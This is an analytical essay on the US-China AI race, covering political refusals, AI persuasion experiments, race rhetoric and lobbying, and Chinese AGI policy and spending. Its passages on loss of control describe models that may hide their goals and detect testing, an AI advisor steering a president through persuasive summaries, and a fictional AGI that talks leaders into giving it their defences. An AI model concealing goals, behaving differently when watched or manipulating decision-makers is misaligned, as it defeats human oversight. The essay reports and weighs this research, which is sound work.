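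In the newest comparison, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the location, such as Beijing, Washington or an invented town. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. Their refusals also depended more on whether a request involved organising people than on whose side it was on, so they often refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but deleted posts that could bring people together.

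The broader claim that Chinese models are more restrictive about politics in general has weaker support. Liu and colleagues compared four Chinese and four American models on harmful political requests, such as help with rigging an election, and on other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' extra caution relative to the American models was 18 percentage points larger on the political requests than on the others. But 17 of the 70 possible ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four would have produced a difference at least as large. The difference also disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models.

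Chinese models therefore carry political limits, which are strongest on the subject of China itself. Liu and colleagues found signs of these limits in open-weight models too, so a user in Nairobi could download them with the model. But once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer enforce the limits, and a user with enough skill can remove them. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided.

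#### Minds as a military target

Chinese military writers treat people's perceptions, beliefs and decisions as a domain of war, like the sea or the air, and call it the cognitive domain. The idea builds on the "three warfares" that the Chinese military adopted in 2003, which cover public opinion, psychology and law. In a 2019 study of these writings, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described cognitive domain operations as a new form of psychological warfare combined with cyber operations. The aim is to influence how an enemy thinks and decides, ideally so that it gives up without much fighting. AI could help by writing a different message for each person. These writings are evidence of what Chinese officers would like to do, but they are little evidence of whether it would work.

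Zweibelson (2026) gives an American version in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press). He uses the term "phantasmal war" for a conflict in which the collapse of social cohesion and of a shared sense of reality does more damage than bombs. In his opening scenario, set in 2030, an American AGI urges the country's leaders to give it control of all their defences, and they agree. Within 12 hours a Chinese AGI treats this as a threat and attacks. The two systems destroy each other, along with nearly all advanced technology, and neither country is sure who won.

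This is fiction, and it illustrates the term rather badly because most of the damage is to machines. It is more useful for showing how the kinds of control conflict. The Americans gained the power they wanted over China by giving up power over their own weapons, which an AI had persuaded them to do.

#### How persuasive AI is

The best measurements of AI persuasion come from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was an AI or a human. The researchers compared the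 results with those of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | How many points more AI produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win £1,000. Many then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost by about four points.

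AI seems to out-persuade human debaters by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in long messages that arrived almost instantly. When the researchers made it write at a debater's length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

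In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants about the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months.

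An average shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale falls far short of control over a population. The participants were paid to discuss politics for a quarter of an hour, which most people would avoid. They also heard from only one side, whereas both parties could use AI in an election. Governments that control public debate use many tools, including surveillance and the threat of prison, and a chatbot that avoids certain subjects adds little to these.

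There are two reasons not to dismiss the results, though. First, people may talk to the same assistant every day for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would accumulate. Second, if both sides in a dispute use the same few models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could then gain power even if everyone had equal access. Their control over the technology would give them control over thought, provided they could make their models do what they wanted.

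### Control over the systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, doubts that anyone will be able to control AGI for long. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the race rests on the idea that intelligence is power, and that each competitor believes it would be the best holder of that power. Companies see themselves as responsible stewards, and governments believe they have to get the power before a hostile country does. They all assume that whoever builds AGI will control it, as with earlier technologies. Aguirre thinks that no human institution could reliably control superintelligence, so the winner of the race would not keep the power it sought.

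This could happen without any rebellion. Suppose a president asks a superintelligent system for advice but can't follow its full reasoning and has to rely on a summary. The system could have written an equally convincing summary for the opposite decision. Aguirre says calling this "advice" is misleading because the system is really telling the president what to do. The persuasion experiments give this some support, since participants were already bad at telling true claims from false ones in a short chat about ordinary policy.

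Aguirre's argument is stronger for superintelligence than for AGI. Skilled people can check the work of a system about as good as they are, at least if they have time. A race leaves them less time, and if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, they would soon be unable to check the work at all. But his claim that control is impossible goes beyond the evidence. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no such threat.

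In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues published an argument that doesn't depend on certainty. They think a race between the United States and China carries three risks: America could lose, the race could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

The risk of war comes partly from ignorance. Governments can count missiles by satellite but have no comparable way to measure AI capability, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. A government might also attack because it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is an extreme case of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders might not attack, because they may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because bombing the data centres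 of a nuclear power would be extraordinarily dangerous. They answer that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

The risk of losing control comes from how developers train AI. Training rewards a system for behaving as its developers want, but many goals could produce the same good behaviour, and developers can't yet see which one the system has. It may behave differently once people start using it for real work. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced models can often detect when they are being tested. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time to solve this problem. A race also draws money and people away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together.

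The obvious way to reduce the risk of losing the race is to go faster, but that makes the other two risks worse. A government that thinks defeat would be as bad as extinction may accept those greater risks. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

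#### Whether a lead buys caution

People who favour racing can reasonably reply that a developer with a comfortable lead can stop to test its systems and still be ahead. Two developers who are level can't easily stop, because whoever does falls behind. This is why Aschenbrenner wanted America to build up a lead and then give up part of it to work on safety.

Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on too many things going right. China would have to refrain from attacking while America pulled ahead. Washington would then have to care enough about safety to use its lead for that purpose, and they see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration, which has promised "global AI dominance". They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could protect the country from a foreign dictator but could also help a domestic one.

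A leader with a margin can still be more cautious than one without, but it matters how the leader gets that margin. If American companies get it by training and releasing models faster, they give up testing time now in the hope of having more later. Export controls and better protection against theft could widen the gap without rushing American developers, so they fit this argument much better, although China might find them just as threatening.

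The company that stops must also be the one that holds the lead. The leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese rivals, so if Anthropic stopped for six months to test a model, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it before any Chinese company did.

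## How the race with China became an American argument

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 alarmed people in Washington almost at once. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* that compared the coming contest to the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the argument, also retells a *New Yorker* story about OpenAI's Sam Altman. In 2017 he told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

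When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, he warned that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" with different rules. Two years earlier, he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Chinese competition had very little to do with the scandal, but his warning gave senators a reason to hesitate before regulating.

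Altman had asked for public money and Zuckerberg for fewer rules. Companies have gone on making both requests in China's name.

Military suppliers soon took up the argument. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and the Pentagon, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells software to armies, said that either "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. The timing doesn't prove that their warnings caused the increase.

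In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, gave the argument official standing. It told Congress that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It also called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

### Officials who expected AGI

Some officials under President Biden took AGI seriously, and after the release of ChatGPT the idea spread among them that it was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage. According to Transformer, several of the people behind the chip controls of October 2022 had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

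Earlier American restrictions had named particular Chinese companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the October 2022 rules as a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind all frontier AI. The rules didn't stop Chinese developers. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits.

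Biden's officials talked in public about bias, misinformation and jobs as well as China. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that the officials were "unusually blunt" in private, and that every move was meant to keep China from getting to AI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage. The reporters were summarizing unnamed officials, though the chip controls fit their account well.

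### What the companies asked for

The day after he attended Donald Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code at the bottom led to a letter with a five-point plan. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which Sacks said had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

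The new administration kept the race but changed what counted as winning it. Several of its officials doubted that AGI was near, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If the race is not to AGI, there is less reason to keep chips from China. Sacks said that America would win if the world ran on "the American technology stack", meaning its chips, data centres and models. Phenomenal World (2025) offers a commercial explanation for the change: technology companies had made what money they could under the controls and were looking abroad for more.

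The race has supported very different requests, as the examples that Transformer collected make clear:

| Who | What they wanted | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter export controls on chips | China could overtake America if it built powerful AI first |
| Nvidia | Looser export controls on chips | America wins by sharing its technology with the world |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre building, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | American AI must prevail over autocratic Chinese AI |
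| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm | Defeat of a California safety bill | The bill would let China take the lead |
| American Edge Project, which Meta funds | No patchwork of state AI laws | State laws would give China a chance to surge ahead |

Anthropic and Nvidia hold incompatible views on whether selling chips to China helps or hurts America. Accepting that America is racing China doesn't settle which of them is right.

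#### The case against state laws

California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill. At a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

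Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, says policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds once he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that advocates a restrained foreign policy. The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the magazine that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot because it works. But lobbyists are poor judges of their own persuasiveness, and their repeated use of the argument doesn't prove that it works, since companies often keep paying for advertisements that have no effect.

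The race argument seems to have had a mixed effect on law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size rather than by how risky their uses were. Cruz then backed a long federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The race argument seems to have a good deal of influence with presidents but less with senators, who have their states' interests to consider.

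### How common the race talk is

In a 2020 study, CSET tried to measure how the news media describe AI development as a race. Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by Reuters, *Foreign Affairs* and *Defense One*, which covers the American military. They looked for any description of a race between two or more competitors, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". They then sorted each use by whether the writer was explaining the world, urging people to change something, or criticising the idea of a race.

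The number of articles with race language grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015. The share can fall while the number rises if total coverage of AI grows faster. If race language appeared in 30 of 100 articles one year and in 90 of 600 a few years later (invented figures), readers would see three times as many race stories, but the share would fall from 30% to 15%.

The 2015 peak also means that talk of a race was common two years before China published its plan. This weakens the view that the plan started such talk, though CSET also counted rivalry between companies, so much of the early talk may have had nothing to do with China. The narrower phrase "AI arms race" clearly did become common later. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) cites figures from an earlier article showing that the phrase had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by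 late 2018. Google's totals are a crude measure, but errors in them are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

Most references to the race in CSET's sample were explanations, though a growing share were calls to action or criticisms. In the United States, the calls to action came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, and abroad from the French and Russian governments. CSET called its findings provisional, and they end three years before ChatGPT's release.

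The newer studies interpret texts closely instead of counting them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. One of its themes is "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. An article summarised by BISA, the British International Studies Association, compares the stories that different powers tell about AI. In the American story, the United States is a leader under challenge that has to win the race, or at least not lose it, and Europe is a friendly partner but a difficult one because it regulates so much. Such studies can show that senior people think in these terms, but not whether more of them do so than five years ago.

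### Who benefits, and whether they are right

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and three co-authors have studied how technology companies used the race to win export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. One co-author also wrote the Transformer history, which draws heavily on that research. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". They add that this resembles earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

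The research is good evidence about the interests of those making the argument. OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one on copyright. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* urged America to out-build China. Soon after publishing it, he started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now worth more than $1.5 billion. AI Now Institute's *US China AI Race* had found that the loudest voices came mostly from the technology industry and the defence establishment.

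These accounts are less independent than they look. Hashim, the journalist who told Responsible Statecraft that the China argument works, is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and also edits Transformer. Transformer discloses that its main funder is a foundation that also paid for much of the research world it describes, including CSET. Still, anyone can check the advertisements and testimony, which are public.

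The companies have a motive to warn about a race with China, but they may still be right. Finding out whether China is racing towards AGI requires looking at what China is doing. The companies' motive is a reason to ask for evidence, especially for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Altman's claim about a Chinese Manhattan Project.

The companies' motives are more mixed than their lobbying suggests. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes how AI companies went from promising to benefit all of humanity to warning about China in about two years. She calls this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem legitimate. She thinks companies do it partly to avoid unwanted rules and attract government support. But in the early writings of Altman and Amodei, she also finds a sincere belief that AI is a winner-take-all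 game. She agrees with them that AI is too powerful to let a rival have the advantage, but objects that saying so loudly may persuade Beijing to join the race.

He and Heeks, who reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war", also found that securitisation largely drives the idea. They report, but do not test, critics' objections that the idea exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors.

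### The security case

People who make the security case start by noting that the Chinese government surveils its citizens and suppresses dissent. They expect it to use better AI to do more of both. Altman warned in 2024 that if China took the lead, it would force American companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons to use against other countries. Wang argued that the country whose armed forces adopt new technology most quickly and effectively wins wars.

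They also think China can't be trusted to keep a bargain. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argued that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop others from enforcing China's obligations. The institute traces the technological contest to a deeper disagreement about how to organise the world. On this view, a race would exist even if no company had lobbied for one.

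Chip smuggling adds to the distrust. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports on an April 2026 House committee hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called the smuggling of advanced chips "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement".

Much of this case holds up without AGI. An army that finds its targets faster has an advantage even if AI never learns to do most office work, and China's treatment of dissidents is a matter of record. But the case does much less to justify light regulation at home. Suppose a law required safety tests that delayed every American model by a month. A seven-month lead would shrink to six months and stay there, because each new model would be only a month late. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what the tests would catch, which has little to do with China. Smuggling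 is a reason to enforce export controls, but it gives California no reason to drop its tests.

### Sputnik, the Moon and the bomb

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, and a frightened United States responded by creating NASA and spending heavily on science. People who want public money for technology therefore often compare new developments to Sputnik. Commentators have repeatedly described the 2017 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie as China's Sputnik moment. In 2025, Andreessen called the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a Sputnik moment, this time for the United States.

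The Manhattan Project has a similar appeal. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on it to build AGI. But the Manhattan Project was a secret government effort to build one weapon, and its scientists knew within seconds of the first test that they had succeeded. Private companies are building AI to sell to the public, and they don't agree on what AGI is. The space race is also a poor comparison, because everyone could see when someone had landed on the Moon.

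Cold War history also contains a warning that people who invoke it tend to omit. McInerney cites Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who argue that the United States built far more nuclear weapons than it needed because it wrongly believed that first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union had got ahead. After Sputnik, many Americans feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead.

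In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) uses the same history to argue for diplomacy. Drexel works at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and regards Beijing as a serious danger. He thinks America gained more from nuclear diplomacy than from its short monopoly on the bomb. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, which made America look responsible and pushed the Soviets into building reactors abroad at great expense. Drexel doesn't fully support his claim about diplomacy, and historians could dispute what won the Cold War. Still, if the same events can be used to argue for both a crash programme and an arms treaty, we can't choose between the two policies on the basis of those events alone.

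### A contest of civilisations

Kerry McInerney, who studies race and technology, thinks the fear of Chinese AI draws on a much older fear of China. She calls it "Yellow Techno-Peril", after "Yellow Peril", the old racist idea that Asian peoples would overrun the West. In 2022 and 2023 she used daily Google alerts for eight phrases, such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", to find articles. She then analysed the language of the relevant ones, which were mostly from American media.

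McInerney found prominent people describing the competition as a clash between civilisations, an idea that the political scientist Samuel Huntington made famous in 1993. Craig Smith, a journalist who worked with the national security commission, traced China's supposed advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" with which its citizens accept control. Richard Moore, an American general, suggested that his country's approach to military AI was more ethical because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society". McInerney argues that if the rivals differ that deeply, cooperation begins to look impossible.

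McInerney draws a parallel with Japan. In the 1980s many Americans believed that Japanese industry was about to overtake theirs, and their fear of Japanese companies spread to anyone who looked Japanese. In 1982 two Detroit car workers beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, to death and blamed him for lost jobs in their industry. McInerney sees the same confusion of people with governments in the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

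Japan is a useful comparison because it was a democracy and an American ally. Americans still panicked about an Asian competitor that posed no military threat to them, and the predictions of Japanese dominance turned out to be wrong. The comparison has limits, since China has a large army, a one-party government and a claim on Taiwan, which give people reasons to worry that they didn't have with Japan.

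McInerney shows that influential people use civilisational language, but not how common it is, because she picked her articles and didn't count the ones without it. She also suggests, but doesn't establish, that this language influenced policy. The China Initiative covered much more than AI, and actual cases of espionage helped to prompt it. But the language has persisted. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that after R1 came out, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

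#### Whether the leader's values spread

The belief that the winner's culture will prevail makes the race seem more important than an ordinary contest for markets. Drexel calls this idea "breakaway tech dominance" and says that American leaders mostly take it for granted. The best example of it is Britain, whose law, language and institutions spread around the world along with its steam engines. If AI works in the same way, America only has to stay ahead for its values to prevail.

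Drexel doubts it, though he shares the fear of Chinese values spreading. He thinks the two countries are too close for either to pull far ahead. He also gives a good counterexample, the internet, whose inventors did not get to decide how it would be used. American engineers designed it to be open and hard to control, but China turned it into an instrument of censorship and surveillance with help from American companies.

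He therefore thinks America should focus more on the values that developers build into AI and on setting international rules. He wants a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI would look like. He fears a world full of cheap, authoritarian Chinese AI that outsells slightly better American products.

Drexel's argument rests entirely on historical cases, and they don't all support the same conclusion. Britain also had an empire and a navy, so its engines can't fully explain the spread of English law. Users outside China can remove the censorship from Chinese models, as Perplexity did with R1, just as China was able to remove the openness from the internet. His claim that technical leadership isn't enough is better supported, because one clear failure is sufficient to show it.

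### Prophecies of the end

In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Jon Lindsay (2025), who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, compares talk of AGI to eschatology, the branch of theology about the end of the world. In the stories he mocks, a godlike machine arrives around 2027, the faithful upload their minds and live for ever, and everyone else suffers a robot apocalypse.

The investor Peter Thiel uses the religious terms openly. Christian writers have long argued about the Antichrist, who will rule the world before the end, and the katechon, a force that holds the end back. In Lindsay's account, Thiel thinks that fear of AGI and climate change is preparing the way for a global tyranny, and he has named the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as candidates for Antichrist. On this view, military competition and surveillance states armed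 with AI hold the tyrant back, whereas people who fear AGI might cast regulation as the katechon. Someone who shares Thiel's view would see a race between nations as a safeguard and might see an agreement to end it as the catastrophe.

Lindsay argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves, and that anything follows from a contradiction. His main example is Henry Kissinger's last book, written with Schmidt and others, which describes AI as both "a key determinant of order in the world" and an "unselectively destabilizing force". That isn't much of a contradiction, because a real technology can have both effects. Nuclear weapons deterred great-power war and also nearly caused one.

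He is more persuasive about money. He quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029, and points out that contractors who build AI weapons gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory. Promises of paradise and warnings of apocalypse both help to sell AI. But a danger can be real even when some people have an incentive to exaggerate it. It can also be real when people describe it in religious language, as they did with the atomic bomb.

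Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, if AGI means one system that exceeds people in every kind of thinking. He relies on the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" to conclude that they can't supply the judgment war requires. That may be a good reason to keep officers in charge of weapons, but it only weakly supports near-certainty about what AI will be able to do in fifteen years, since a system could conceivably outperform people at research or hacking without caring about either.

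He doesn't try to show that religious ideas have shaped American policy, and the evidence for that is thin. Vice President JD Vance once worked at Thiel's investment firm Mithril, and Transformer reports that Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. But Vance could easily share Thiel's dislike of regulation without sharing his views on the Antichrist.

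## What China says and does about AGI

Chinese officials, companies and budgets provide mixed evidence for the American argument's assumption that China is also racing to AGI. A speech by Xi Jinping is weak evidence of what DeepSeek is trying to build, and Beijing won't necessarily pay for a founder's ambitions.

### What the government says

Americans usually cite the 2017 plan, in which the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition. The plan's goals were for China to keep up with the world's best by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and by 2030 be the world's main centre of AI innovation, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. The industry ministry now puts that industry's value above 1.2 trillion yuan ($179 billion), according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*, a Bulgarian report from December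 2026. If the ministry counts the same things as the planners did, China met the industry target about four years early, although no one had built AGI.

Chinese leaders do talk about winning. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition. In May 2026 the head of a state research academy wrote about AI's "competitive landscape" in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, and repeated Xi's view that AI is a strategic question for China (Yu, 2026, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). But a country can compete hard over AI, as it does over cars or solar panels, without believing that the first to reach AGI wins everything.

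Officials have also mentioned AGI by name, though translation makes it hard to tell how much they meant. In April 2023 the Politburo said China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it literally means "general artificial intelligence", and officials also use it for general-purpose models such as chatbots. A month later Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, covering computing power, training data and applications.

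China's main national AI policy since August 2025 has been AI Plus, which aims to put AI into every part of the economy. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* gives its timetable. The State Council wants the penetration rate of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China is supposed to have a fully AI-based economy and society by 2035, but neither this goal nor the earlier targets require AGI.

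Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He didn't mention AGI or superintelligence. He wanted AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" that always stays under human control, and said its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He was speaking to foreign guests he hoped to win over, so the speech is better evidence of how China wants to look than of what it is building.

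The speech was the first known time Xi had warned about "loss of control" of AI specifically, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She cautioned that he may not share the worries of Western safety researchers, because "controllable" AI in Chinese policy can also mean AI that the party controls or that runs on Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders take safety more seriously now that their own models are near the frontier.

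*Qiushi* went further in November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The warning suggests that people close to the leadership take runaway AI seriously, but the article didn't call for slowing down. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion could conclude either that China should hold back or that it should get there first.

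Some Chinese scientists do want to hold back. In February 2026 Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts the interview. Zeng is a researcher and doesn't set policy, but his interviewer works for the party's main newspaper.

### What the companies want

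Chinese developers are much more open about wanting AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that AGI was the company's goal and might take two, five or ten years. He said his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been an obstacle. He thought China had imitated for too long, and *AGI Race*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, quotes his warning that the country would always be a follower if this continued.

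Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has also described AGI as his aim. Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu, says it is dedicated to AGI that benefits humanity. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". American companies state the same ambitions.

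jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Alibaba is an exception. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was now certain to arrive and would only be a beginning, after which AI would go on to surpass humans and improve itself. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had the same commercial reason to predict superintelligence as American executives who need customers for their data centres.

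Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, was less confident. In January 2026 he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at 20% or less. He said serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to next-generation research.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research institute, says Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Qian's point is mainly about government plans, but it applies to company slogans too. A company can say it wants AGI without having the money to train the models, so it also matters what Chinese companies can afford.

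### Money and chips

The best available comparison of spending is second-hand, from a trading blog. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would together spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related capital projects in 2026. The equivalent for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (TikTok's owner) was about $102 billion, less than a seventh as much.

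The Chinese figure may be too low. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance had borrowed $29.6 billion to help increase its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. Tencent spent 52.8 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in the second quarter, up 176% from a year earlier. If ByteDance reached its ceiling and Tencent kept up that rate, the two companies would account for nearly all of the $102 billion, leaving almost nothing for Alibaba and Baidu. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the American companies would still be spending almost four times as much.

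The gap in private investment is wider. Khan (2026), in *Will AI tear down the wall or build another?*, cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the United States attracts about 23 times as much as China. State funds make up some of the difference. China set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion at the time) in 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) in January 2025. The AI fund will be spent over years, and its total is a little over 1% of what the five American companies planned to spend in 2026. Local governments also put money into data centres and start-ups, which makes the Chinese total hard to estimate.

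Qian argues that the shortage of advanced chips and memory limits China far more than anything else. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little use to a developer without chips. The large supply of Chinese engineers doesn't make up for the shortage either. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff, and Chinese companies paid roughly an eighth of what American ones did. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

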